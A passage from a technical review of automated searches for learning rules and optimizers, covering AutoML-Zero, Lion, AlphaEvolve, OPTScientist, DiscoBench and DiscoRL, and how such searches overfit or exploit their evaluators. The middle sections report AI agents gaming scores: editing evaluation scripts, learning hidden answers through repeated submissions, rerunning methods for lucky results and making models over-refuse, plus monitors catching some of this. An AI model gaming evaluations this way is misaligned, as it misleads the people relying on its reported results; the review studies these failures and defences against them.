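3. It runs Predict alone on new examples and measures the error.
4. It repeats this on several tasks and takes the median result.

The population starts as 100 to 1,000 empty programs. In each cycle, the system picks ten at random, copies the best, usually mutates the copy, and discards the oldest program in the population. A mutation inserts or deletes an instruction, changes one argument, or replaces all the instructions in a function with random ones.

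Good programs are extremely rare. Even for linear regression, with only the necessary operations allowed, random sampling found about one acceptable program in ten million. The search therefore has to be fast, and each processor core gets through 2,000 to 10,000 programs per second. To save time, the search runs a new program for ten training steps and ten predictions, and if the outputs match those of an earlier program, it reuses that program's score. This means that two programs whose outputs differ only later in training would get the same score.

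To see whether the search could find a known algorithm, Real and colleagues generated data with small neural networks that had random weights. When they used a single network, the winning program contained that network's weights as constants. When they used 100 different networks, no single set of fixed weights could fit them all, and the search produced a two-layer network trained by backpropagation. The researchers had limited the search to the operations such a network needs, which made the discovery much easier.

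When the searches used a much longer list of operations and simple image tasks, 13 of 20 found a program that beat a hand-designed two-layer network on tasks held out from the search. On full-sized images, the best program reached 84.1% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for the network, which was tuned with the same total compute.

That program relied on the order in which the evaluation code called its functions. At the end of Predict, it replaced the weights with the sum of all earlier weights, and at the start of Learn, it put the current ones back. The swap had no effect during training, but Learn never ran during evaluation, so the summed weights stayed in place. For classification, this has the same effect as averaging the weights, an established technique. Someone who deployed the program and let it keep learning after every prediction would lose this benefit without any error message.

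### Rules that changed with the task

Real and colleagues then started searches from the working network and varied the tasks, with 30 runs per condition. With only 80 training examples, 8 runs added random noise inside the network, while none did with 800 examples. With 10 passes over the data instead of 100, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that decays over time, compared with 3 of the 30 control runs. Both changes make sense because noise can reduce overfitting and decay is a standard way to finish training quickly.

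The third change is harder to explain. With ten image classes instead of two, 24 of 30 runs computed the learning rate by transforming the mean of the model's own weight matrix. None of the 30 controls did. Real and colleagues write that they don't know why. The difference is far too large for chance, so the mechanism probably helps, but they could not tell how even with the complete code. Computing the learning rate this way also leaves the user without an independent step size to set. The step size would change with the starting weights and with anything that shifted their mean during training.

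Ordinary settings can be hidden in the same way. A program might use the product of a vector with itself as its learning rate because that number happened to suit the search tasks. Tuning every constant in the program did not solve this, so the researchers had to find such lines by hand and replace them with adjustable constants. To work out what other lines did, they looked for patterns that recurred in independent searches. They then tested whether these patterns helped by deleting them and by inserting them into simpler programs.

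### How the search arrived at Lion

Chen and colleagues searched only for the update rule. Each program receives a weight, its gradient and the scheduled learning rate, stores at most two variables between steps, and returns an update. The language has 45 mathematical functions and no loops or conditional statements. The searches started from AdamW because the best of two million random programs had been much worse.

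Before running a candidate, the system checked that its types and shapes fit together and whether an equivalent program had already been scored. This reduced the compute needed about tenfold. A typical search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs and ran 20,000 to 30,000 of them, each for under 20 minutes on one chip. Programs can keep improving on such small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on a task ten times larger, and moved those that beat the baseline there to one 100 times larger. The target models could take more than 10,000 times the compute of the search tasks.

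By the end of a search, about 70% of the statements in a program had no effect on its output. They were useful during the search because a mutation changes only one statement, and a statement with no effect can become part of a later improvement. Software removed these statements afterwards, and people simplified the rest. People dropped an arcsine and a clipping step after seeing no loss of quality, and recognized that dividing a number by the square root of its square gives its sign.

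One simplification changed the rule slightly. Two statements mixed the gradient into the running average with constants 0.899 and 1.109, which together amount to a single decay rate of 0.997. Chen and colleagues rounded the constants to 0.9 and 1.1, which gives 0.99, so the published rule has a memory of roughly 100 steps instead of 330. The evidence for Lion therefore comes from their later tests of the simplified rule, and the original program's search score says little about it. The result is

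$$c_t = 0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\,[\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t) + \lambda\theta_{t-1}\,], \qquad m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

Suppose that Lion and Adam have both stored an average gradient of 0.010 for some parameter, and that Adam's average squared gradient is 0.0004. Let the step size be 0.001 for Adam and 0.0001 for Lion, a ratio that Chen and colleagues often used. Without weight decay, and late enough in training to ignore Adam's bias correction, one step looks like this:

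| New gradient | Mixed with the average | Adam's change | Lion's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.00050 | −0.00010 |
| −0.05 | 0.004 | −0.00020 | −0.00010 |
| −0.10 | −0.001 | +0.00005 | +0.00010 |

In the last row, the old and new gradients almost cancel, so Adam barely moves, while Lion takes a full step in the new direction. The size of Lion's step doesn't depend on how strong the evidence is, but its formula shows exactly how far a step can go. Replacing AdamW with Lion at the same learning rate makes the steps much too large.

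Using two decay rates was important. A small vision transformer trained with Lion reached 79.5% accuracy on ImageNet, but only 78.2% when Chen and colleagues used one rate for both purposes. Earlier searches had treated the running average as a fixed input, so they could not have found a rule with two rates. A theoretical account of Lion came later.

Chen and colleagues reported several cases where Lion helped little or not at all. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, it reached 76.45% on ImageNet, compared with 76.34% for AdamW and 76.22% for SGD. Its advantage shrank with strong data augmentation, and they expected no advantage with batches smaller than 64. It also made little or no difference to a text-to-image model and to masked language modelling. Most importantly, language models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters reached the same perplexity (a measure of how well they predict text)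 with Lion as with Adafactor, a hand-designed optimizer that saves memory. Chen and colleagues suspect that the choice of optimizer matters less when the dataset is very large and high-quality.

A later evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (Marfinetz, 2025), also arrived at sign-based updates, which its rule combines with Adam-style terms. The rule's moving averages weight recent steps more heavily than Adam's do, which may simply suit the 500-step training runs that the search used.

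### AlphaEvolve's loop

Random mutations waste most of their attempts. In 2025, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, described a system in which a language model reads earlier programs and proposes edits. The user supplies a working program, marks the blocks that may change, and writes an evaluator that returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps:

1. It draws a parent program from a database, along with some other past programs as inspiration.
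2. It builds a prompt from these programs, their scores and any background material.
3. A language model answers with edits, each of which gives an exact piece of the existing code and its replacement.
4. The system applies the edits and runs the evaluator, often on easy test cases first so that weak programs drop out early.
5. It stores the new program with its scores. The database preserves variety as well as high scores.

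FunSearch, an earlier system from the same company, evolved single functions of 10 to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. AlphaEvolve can change hundreds of lines and needs thousands of samples. It can also use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one candidate, which is enough for small but realistic training runs.

For some problems, the evaluator can verify that an answer is correct. When Novikov and colleagues searched for faster ways to multiply matrices, the evaluator rounded the entries of each solution to integers or half-integers so that it could check the solution exactly. No comparable check exists for a general learning rule. Its score measures performance on tasks people chose, and a program may raise the score by exploiting the evaluator.

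Peran, Hobor and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, rate the auditability of such searches as medium because the code they produce is readable but has no formal guarantees. They also criticize the searches' reproducibility, since only 4 of 140 FunSearch runs found its best-known result, and outsiders cannot repeat AlphaEvolve's production results because these depend on proprietary infrastructure.

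### Learning rules for games

*Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for learning rules for games such as poker, where players have hidden information. A standard method for these games is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which plays against itself for many rounds. In each situation, it adds up the regret for every action, meaning how much more that action would have earned than the current strategy. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive regret. It outputs its average strategy over all rounds. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this average provably approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

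AlphaEvolve could rewrite three parts of this method: how it accumulates regret, how it turns regret into a strategy, and how it averages strategies. Programs were scored on their exploitability after 1,000 rounds of four small games. Exploitability is how much players could gain on average by switching to their best response. Compared with seven hand-designed versions of CFR, the winning program, VAD-CFR, had the lowest exploitability on 15 of 18 games. The search had not used 14 of those 18 games.

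The program is named after a mechanism that tracks how volatile the regrets are. Removing that mechanism made typical exploitability about seven times higher on the four search games, but only about 7% higher on the others. The researchers then cut the full program to three components, which made it about six times more exploitable on the search games but 24% less exploitable on the others. They had looked at results on those other games when deciding what to keep, so the 24% is probably somewhat optimistic.

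One of the three surviving components leaves the first 500 strategies out of the average. That is half of the evaluator's 1,000 rounds, and anyone who stopped after 400 rounds would have no average to use. A reader can spot this in the code, which would be much harder with a network's weights. But the researchers have no convergence proof for either version, and both come from a single AlphaEvolve run.

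### Whole update rules for reinforcement learning

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) gave language models more freedom in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. GPT-5.2 or Claude 4.5 Opus wrote complete training procedures, either by rewriting one major component of a parent program or by combining two parents. The policy network and the Adam optimizer stayed fixed. Each candidate procedure trained a policy five times in each of five environments, and one generation took about 30 hours on four A100 GPUs.

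The researchers wanted unfamiliar rules, so their prompts banned standard mechanisms, including bootstrapping and policy gradients. The main prompt also banned cross-entropy methods and imitation learning. Yet one of the two winning rules, CG-FPD, uses a cross-entropy method. It learns a model of the environment, samples short sequences of actions, and uses the cross-entropy method to repeatedly shift the sampling towards sequences with high predicted scores. It then trains the policy to copy the first actions of the best sequences, which is also close to imitation learning. Nothing in the selection process enforced this part of the prompt.

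The results were mixed. In Swimmer, a simulated swimming task, CG-FPD reached a return of 248, compared with 95 for PPO and 88 for soft actor-critic, another hand-designed rule. In the walking task Walker2d, it reached 1,604, compared with 3,163 for PPO and 4,595 for soft actor-critic. Neither task was part of the search, but Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the evolved rules' settings separately for each environment. They also scored every rule by its best performance during training, so later declines did not lower the score, and performance under both winning rules often rose and fell. They acknowledge that the rules recombine existing mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

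### A language with a type checker

A compiler can enforce some restrictions that a language model might not follow if they were only stated in a prompt. In *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), language models write optimizers in a small typed programming language. Every value in a program has a type, such as a single number, a vector, a matrix, or one number per row of a matrix. A momentum optimizer takes three lines, which declare a decay rate, define a running average of gradients, and name that average as the update.

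The compiler rejects a program before training if it applies a matrix operation to something that isn't a matrix, stores history in an incompatible shape, or returns an update that doesn't fit the parameter. Programs also can't change the model directly, because the training loop applies the update. These checks cover a program's form and not its behaviour, so a program that moved every weight in the direction that increases the loss would still pass.

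Language models fill four roles in the search. A Theorist proposes a hypothesis, a Designer writes several programs based on it, an Engineer compiles and runs them and may try to fix them, and a Reviewer scores the results. If the search stalls, the system can add new operations to the language, but only as shorthand for combinations of existing ones, and it cannot change the compiler.

The selected optimizer, RS-MR, is an extension of Muon that updates weight matrices, while AdamW handles the other parameters. With $m_t$ again the running average of gradients, and apart from a clip on $d_t$, RS-MR's update is

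$$U_t = s_t\, a_t\, \frac{\mathrm{orth}(\mathrm{rownorm}(m_t))}{d_t}, \qquad d_t = 1 + 0.3\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{RMS}(m_t^2)}{0.1}\right)$$

The gates $s_t$ and $a_t$ lie between 0 and 1 and shrink the update in blocks of the matrix where it disagrees with the gradient. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Li, Feng and colleagues describe $d_t$ as damping that prevents overly large updates. But the input to $\sigma$ in $d_t$ can't be negative, so $\sigma$ is at least 0.5 there and $d_t$ always lies between 1.15 and 1.3. If the entries of $m_t$ are around 0.01, $d_t$ stays at about 1.15 and acts as a constant that the step size could absorb. A reviewer can work this out from the formula in a few minutes, without running anything.

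On a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, RS-MR reached 0.7984 bits per byte (lower is better) after 3,000 steps, compared with 0.8029 for Muon. All ten discovered optimizers tested on this benchmark beat Muon, so the improvement probably isn't due to selecting one lucky result. The best five were within 0.0001 of each other, too close to say that RS-MR is the best. AdamW reached 0.898 and Lion 0.920. The gap between AdamW and Muon is about 20 times the gap between Muon and RS-MR, which may mean that AdamW's settings did not suit the model.

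### What a reviewer receives

| Search | What it can express | What it rules out in advance | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Model, starting weights and learning rule together | Loops, batches of examples, ready-made derivatives | Raw instructions with unlabelled variables |
| Lion's search | Updates computed from gradients and two stored variables | Type and shape errors, extra memory, loops, advanced second-order methods | A short formula, after manual simplification |
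| AlphaEvolve on CFR | Any Python code inside three functions of CFR | Changes to the rest of CFR | Commentable code with many interacting parts |
| Reinforcement learning update rules | Whole training procedures, with extra networks | A different policy network or optimizer; other bans depend on the prompt | A long Python class that learns its own model of the environment |
| OPTScientist | Optimizers built from a fixed set of operations | Type and shape errors, direct changes to the model | A short typed program |

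Programs written in the narrow languages are the easiest to review. Every program in Lion's search returns only an update, so a reviewer doesn't have to check whether it also changes the model's predictions, as the best AutoML-Zero program did. But narrow languages also limit novelty. Chen and colleagues say that their language favours optimizers similar to existing ones, and RS-MR is recognizably a version of Muon. The freer searches did not clearly avoid this problem, since the rules that Sygkounas and colleagues found also recombine known ideas.

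None of these languages limits how far an update can move the model or requires it to reduce the loss. Lion has a strict limit on its step, but only because the winning program happened to end in a sign function. A compiler could impose a limit on every candidate by fixing the size of the final update, as Celo2 does. Ensuring that updates reduce the loss is harder, because whether they do depends on the model and the data as well as the program.

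## How a search can exploit or overfit its evaluator

A program search ranks candidate rules by their scores, and the rule with the highest score is usually worse than it looks. Training runs are noisy, so the highest of many scores is probably due partly to luck. The rule may also overfit, working well on the search tasks but less well on others. Or it may exploit a flaw in the scoring to score well without doing what people wanted, even on the search tasks.

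Rerunning the winning rule with new random seeds removes the luck from its score, and running it on new tasks reveals overfitting. A rule that exploits a flaw in the evaluator can pass both checks if the new runs and tasks contain the same flaw. To find the exploit, people have to read the rule or change how they score it.

### The best of 1,000 equal candidates

Suppose a search produces 1,000 rules that are all equally good. Each trains a model to 80% accuracy on average, but random starting weights and data order add independent, normally distributed noise to every score, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of 1,000 such scores is, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 81.6%, but a second run of the same rule would give 80% on average.

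The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.03 standard deviations for 4 candidates to 1.77 for 16 and about 4.9 for a million. Scoring each of the 1,000 rules four times and averaging would halve the error but take 3,000 extra runs. Rerunning only the winner takes one extra run and gives an unbiased but noisy estimate.

Real candidates differ in quality. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for this case. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of true quality, $e$ the standard deviation of the noise, and $\kappa_K$ the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal values. If the noise is independent between candidates, the winner's score exceeds its true quality by an average of

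$$\kappa_K\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}$$

Half of the winner's lead over the average candidate is real if $s = e$, and 90% is real if $s = 3e$. Luck is therefore most misleading late in a search, when the leading candidates are nearly equal, as the five best OPTScientist optimizers were.

Only noise that differs between candidates has this effect. If every candidate faces the same unusually easy test questions, all the scores rise together and the ranking stays the same. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) measured the bias in automated model selection and found that it grew with the search budget. At the largest budget it was 0.27 accuracy points, about a fifth of the 1.30 points estimated from a simple bound.

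Reusing a small test set can cause much larger errors. Hu and Tang had language models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions, and kept each rewrite that scored better on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on questions outside the set. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. In related runs, at most 39% of the rewrites after the first were real improvements, so the loop had many chances to accept a harmful change that happened to score well. These loops changed instructions rather than learning rules, but AlphaEvolve also selects programs by their scores on a finite set of tasks.

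### Hidden tasks in DiscoBench

To measure overfitting, researchers must keep some tasks out of the search. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang et al., 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a task generator that does this for 14 areas of machine learning. In each task, an AI agent writes one or more parts of a training program, such as the optimizer, loss function or network architecture, and can run experiments on the search datasets. DiscoGen creates the files for the hidden datasets only after the agent has finished, and it replaces every file the agent was not supposed to change. In one reinforcement learning task, the search uses the games Breakout and Freeway, and the hidden games are Asterix and Space Invaders.

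DiscoGen can produce about 99 billion tasks, but this number overstates their variety. A task can use each dataset in its area for search, use it as a hidden test, or leave it out, so 17 datasets allow about 129 million splits. One area, multi-agent reinforcement learning, accounts for 98% of the tasks.

Goldie and colleagues tested three open-weight language models from 2025 on DiscoBench, a small fixed set of these tasks for comparing agents. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a valid algorithm in 65.7% of runs, Devstral 2 in 52.4% and GPT-OSS 120B in 52.0%. When the agents had to write all the editable parts at once, the rates fell to between 17.8% and 40.5%. Much stronger models now exist, so these rates are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

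The comparison between search and hidden datasets is more informative. To measure the algorithms' quality separately from how often runs failed, Goldie and colleagues repeated the tasks with one editable part until each model had three valid algorithms, leaving out a few tasks where this would have cost too much. They rated the results on the Elo scale used in chess, with standard hand-designed code as the baseline. DeepSeek-V3.2, the best agent, was 31 points behind the baseline on the search datasets, an expected win rate of about 46%, and 155 points behind on the hidden ones, an expected win rate of about 29%.

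Some of the overfitting was crude, with agents hardcoding data dimensions from the search datasets, so their code failed on data of another shape. The algorithms that performed best on their search datasets also generally transferred badly to other datasets. Goldie and colleagues picked out two algorithms that transferred especially well, and neither had been the best on its search datasets.

Overfitting may not fully explain the fall against the baseline. Goldie and colleagues reserved slow-running datasets for the hidden set, so the two sets differ in more than whether the agent had seen them. The baselines may also have had an advantage, because people had years to develop and select standard methods on well-known datasets, some of which are in the hidden set.

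A second experiment suggests that more varied search tasks help. Goldie and colleagues had another language model improve the agent's instructions over 30 rounds, using 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. In the areas used for tuning, the agent's rating on hidden datasets rose from 965 with one task to 1067 with 30. In four areas not used for tuning, it rose only from 983 to 1024, with overlapping error ranges. Ratings on the search datasets showed no such trend, so they would not have revealed the improvement.

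### Flaws in the score itself

*The LLM Proposes, the Benchmark Disposes* (2026) studied searches for optimization algorithms on a benchmark whose best answer lies at the centre of the allowed region. An algorithm can do well on such a benchmark by pulling its guesses towards the centre, whatever function it is supposed to minimize. An algorithm with this bias became the best so far in 6 of 20 runs. When the researchers moved the best answer away from the centre, this happened in 3 of 20 runs. The difference could easily be due to chance, and language models may propose such shortcuts even when the benchmark doesn't reward them. In the centred runs, the score jumped by a median of 0.18 when a biased algorithm first took the lead.

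A score can also reward performance that nobody has measured. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, searched for programs that solve large logic puzzles. One of their scores used results on small puzzles to predict how much computation a program would need for a puzzle with 2,000 variables. This score ranked one program second out of 414, although nobody had tested that program on more than 320 variables. The program's results on small puzzles fitted a smooth curve almost perfectly, which made the prediction look very favourable. A program that had solved puzzles with 1,810 variables ranked sixth.

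### Anthropic's automated researchers

In two studies Anthropic published in 2026, AI agents invented training methods. These methods mostly combine a training objective with a dataset and are broader than an optimizer, but the agents selected them by score in the same way.

In the April study, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap that a method recovered:

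$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the trained model} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels} - \text{accuracy of the weak model}}$$

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000.

The agents could submit predictions for the test set as often as they liked, so the 0.97 partly reflects repeated searching against that set. Results on other kinds of data are better evidence of how well the methods work. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on maths and 0.47 on code after researchers retuned only its settings. The second-best method recovered 0.75 on maths but made results worse on code.

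A trial on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved performance by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's announcement describes the method used as the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested on a production model. The researchers suspect they extracted the production model's own judgments too crudely, but they also note that the agents' ideas tend to rely on features of particular models and datasets.

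The agents also exploited the scoring. They found accidental patterns in the data that revealed answers, used repeated submissions to pick lucky runs and learn about hidden answers, and sometimes got answers without solving the intended problem. The researchers had not predicted any of these tricks, and new ones appeared after they patched the old ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. On maths and code, methods that relied on patterns in the data also did well on test data the researchers had deliberately made different, because it contained the same patterns.

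In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems, including deception, flattery of users and compliance with disguised harmful requests (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*). The agents trained open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score. For each problem, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on that problem's hidden benchmark. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

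### Why the August methods transferred

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search score | One measure on one kind of data | Combined result on three to five benchmarks |
| What agents submitted | Predictions, without limit | A trained model, after a monitor had approved the code |
| Checks on side effects | None in the score | General ability had to stay within limits |
| Hardest transfer test | A production model with its own data | Open models up to 4.7 times larger |

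The strongest evidence concerns the number of benchmarks. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents optimize a single benchmark for resisting malicious instructions hidden in data, the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, so it made performance on the second one worse. An ordinary average of the three would be a respectable 20%. The August score was a geometric mean, which is zero if there is any benchmark the method fails to improve, so this method would have scored zero.

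In a repeat of the test, three teams of eight agents each optimized a different benchmark of harmful requests. Each team improved its own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero. Some methods also exploited the score by making the model refuse almost everything. On one benchmark, methods that failed a separate check for excessive refusal closed 95.2% of the gap, compared with 43.1% for methods that passed.

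The April method faced a harder transfer test, though. It had to work with a production model and production data, while the August methods transferred to larger open models with the same alignment failure. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study, agents did raise the alignment score of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. But those agents searched directly on that model, so the result doesn't show transfer. Neither study found a method on small open models that then clearly improved a production model.

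Luck also contributed to the August scores, since each reported method was the best of roughly 150 on average. For two problems, the researchers ran separate conversational audits of methods from different parts of the ranking, scoring them from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. On deception, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked method 5.4, and the winner 5.7. On malicious instructions, the scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked methods already achieved most of the benefit, and much of the winners' lead in the ranking may have been luck or overfitting. Four methods per problem are too few to be sure.

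### Defences and their limits

Hidden tasks are the basic defence against overfitting, but using them to choose between methods weakens that defence. Picking the best of ten equally good finalists on a hidden set inflates the winner's score by about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise. Chen, Wen and Kirchner used their hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to study further, and then relied on the audits, which had played no part in the choice. Publishing hidden tasks also makes them less useful, because later language models may be trained on them. Goldie and colleagues plan a private version of DiscoBench for this reason. Hidden data also won't reveal a method that exploits accidental patterns in the search data if it contains the same patterns, as the April study showed.

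A longer final validation helps catch candidates that scored well by luck and rules that work only for short runs. In *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (2026), choosing the final program on separate validation problems improved the test results of every search strategy. However, validation can't recover a good candidate that the search has already discarded. Small validation sets also give imprecise estimates. When Hu and Tang used 64 fresh questions to measure the improvement from a loop, the estimate was right on average but typically off by about 6 points. Their stricter rules for accepting changes during the search didn't reliably improve the final result. Validating learning rules takes a lot of compute because it requires both more training runs and longer ones. Statistical bounds can establish how many fresh runs are enough,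 but only for tasks like the ones in the test.

Isolating the evaluator from the search prevents the most direct cheating. In early experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues saw agents modify the evaluation scripts. DiscoGen blocks this by replacing files, and OPTScientist does so by keeping the compiler and training loop fixed. But isolation protects only the code and data, and the April agents learned about hidden answers through the normal submission system. Wen and colleagues found that capping submissions stopped this only when the cap was extremely strict, at around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of search.

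Monitors can catch some of the remaining cheating. In the August study, they flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. Two thirds of these were reruns of an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and one such rerun reached the top three. The true rate could be higher, and the researchers note that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The check on general ability could also miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten reported models, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them.

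Combining many scores limits the harm from a flaw in any one of them. Zhang and colleagues had language models write 42 scoring functions and gave more weight to those that agreed with the others. The combined ranking put the barely tested puzzle solver 172nd instead of second. But scores from the same language model can share a bias, and weighting them by agreement then reinforces it. The fastest solver in the study came from a search that used only the flawed extrapolating score, although a second search with that score did much worse.

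### People also overfit benchmarks

Human researchers can also overfit an evaluator when they try many ideas, watch the same test scores and publish the best result. Goldie and colleagues compare automated search to this practice. Design choices for Celo2 and ELO also relied on some of the language models later used to report their results. Automated search therefore doesn't introduce a new statistical problem, and new hand-designed optimizers should have to pass the same hidden tests as automatically discovered ones.

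A larger search increases the error from luck by less than the number of candidates suggests. If all candidates are equally good, going from 1,000 to a million raises the expected error only from 3.2 to 4.9 standard deviations. The risk of exploitation probably grows more, because a large search tries many strange programs and keeps any that score well. A person who designs an optimizer usually knows why it should work and would recognize a program that just guesses the centre of the region.

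It is still unclear how much more automated searches overfit than people do. The August study compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, whose best ideas scored lower on all seven problems they tried. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing scores or making revisions, so the comparison can't show how much people overfit when given the same feedback as the agents.

Adam has an advantage over new rules from either source because people have used it for more than a decade on models and data its inventors never saw. This experience works like a very large hidden test, and people have also learned from it where Adam fails. The hand-designed baselines in DiscoBench have been through similar selection, which may partly explain why they held up better on the hidden datasets.

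## Reinforcement learning rules discovered from experience

DiscoRL is a reinforcement learning rule in which a neural network determines most of what an agent predicts and how the agent uses those predictions to change its behaviour. *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., *Nature*, 2025) describes how researchers at Google DeepMind meta-trained this network on the experience of many agents. DiscoRL changes the agents' weights, unlike in-context reinforcement learning. It has beaten hand-designed rules on several game benchmarks, but it trains agents to make predictions that nobody has fully interpreted.

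### Learned Policy Gradient

DiscoRL's forerunner is Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which Oh and colleagues introduced in 2020. For each state $s$, an LPG agent outputs a policy $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ and a list of 30 nonnegative numbers, $y_\theta(s)$, that add up to 1 and have no assigned meaning.

Every 20 time steps, a recurrent network goes backwards through what has just happened. For each step it takes in the reward, the discount factor, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and the predictions $y$ for the current and next states. It outputs a number $\hat\pi$, which determines how much more or less likely the action should become, and a target $\hat y$ for the prediction. The agent's parameters then move in the direction

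$$\Delta\theta \propto \mathbb{E}\left[\hat\pi\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s) - \alpha_y \nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(y_\theta(s)\,\|\,\hat y)\right]$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they match. In a hand-designed actor-critic method, $y$ would be a value estimate and $\hat\pi$ would measure how much better the action turned out than that estimate. LPG's outer loop can learn similar roles for $y$ and $\hat\pi$ or different ones. The network never receives the observation or the action itself, so the same rule can train agents with different kinds of observations and actions.

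Oh and colleagues meta-trained LPG on 15 toy environments. In some, agents collected objects in a small grid, and in others the first action determined a reward that came only at the end. LPG beat A2C, a standard actor-critic method, on most of them. A variant that kept an ordinary value function and learned only the policy part did much worse, so much of LPG's gain came from learning what to predict. Learning this also made meta-training very unstable, and LPG needed several stabilizing measures that the variant didn't need. One tuned the agent's step size separately for each environment. In a new environment, people still have to choose the step size by hand.

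LPG was meta-trained without any Atari games, yet it trained agents that exceeded human scores on 14 of them, though it was behind A2C overall. Adding more toy environments to meta-training, especially ones with delayed rewards, improved the Atari results. *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) later automated the choice of grid worlds, favouring those where the learned rule performed worst relative to a reference algorithm.

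Because LPG's environments were simple, the researchers could compare its predictions with exact values. They held a policy fixed in a grid world and let LPG update only the predictions. Some of the 30 numbers in the prediction $y$ became large near rewards, and these large values then spread to neighbouring positions, as they would in a value function. A small network could recover the true values from $y$ almost as accurately as from an ordinary value estimate. The network could also recover values for shorter time horizons, which the ordinary estimate does not contain.

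Oh and colleagues also started the predictions from two different random points, and LPG brought them to almost the same values. This suggests that the predictions' meaning depends on the rule and not on the particular agent. But this is only an observation from grid worlds, and LPG's predictions could in principle cycle or diverge. The simplest hand-designed value updates provably converge when an agent stores its values in a table.

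### One DiscoRL update

A DiscoRL agent has two prediction vectors without an assigned meaning: $y(s)$ for the state and $z(s,a)$ for each action. It also has two ordinary outputs, an estimate of each action's value and a forecast of its own policy at the next step. People designed the targets for these two. Training then repeats the following steps:

1. The agent acts, and the system records the rewards, the ends of episodes, and the agent's policy and predictions at each step.
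2. The meta-network, which is the learning rule, goes backwards through this record and outputs targets $\hat\pi$, $\hat y$ and $\hat z$. Another recurrent part of it carries a memory from one update to the next for the agent's whole lifetime.
3. An ordinary optimizer such as Adam changes the agent's parameters to bring its outputs closer to the targets.
4. During meta-training only, the outer loop works out how the meta-network's weights affected the agent's return through 20 such updates, and adjusts those weights.

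The loss that the agent minimizes in the third step is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[D(\hat\pi, \pi_\theta(s)) + D(\hat y, y_\theta(s)) + D(\hat z, z_\theta(s,a))\right] + L_{\mathrm{aux}}(\theta)$$

Here $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $L_{\mathrm{aux}}$ covers the two ordinary outputs. The agent treats the targets as constants. With $\varphi$ for the meta-network's weights and $J(\theta)$ for an agent's expected return, the meta-gradient is

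$$\nabla_\varphi J(\varphi) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{d\theta_{20}}{d\varphi}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_\theta J(\theta_{20})\right]$$

The average is over environments and agents. The factor $\nabla_\theta J$ describes how the return changes with the agent's parameters, and a hand-designed actor-critic method estimates it. The other factor describes how the parameters after 20 updates depend on the meta-network, and backpropagation through those updates computes it.

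For example, suppose a small agent chooses between action A, with reward 1, and action B, with reward 0. Its only parameters are two equal scores, which a softmax function turns into probabilities of 0.5 each. If the meta-network's target for A is 0.8, a gradient step of size 0.1 raises A's score by $0.1 \times (0.8 - 0.5) = 0.03$ and lowers B's by the same amount. The probability of A, which equals the expected reward, rises to 0.515. A target of 0.9 would have raised it to 0.520, so the meta-gradient pushes the meta-network towards higher targets for A after similar experience.

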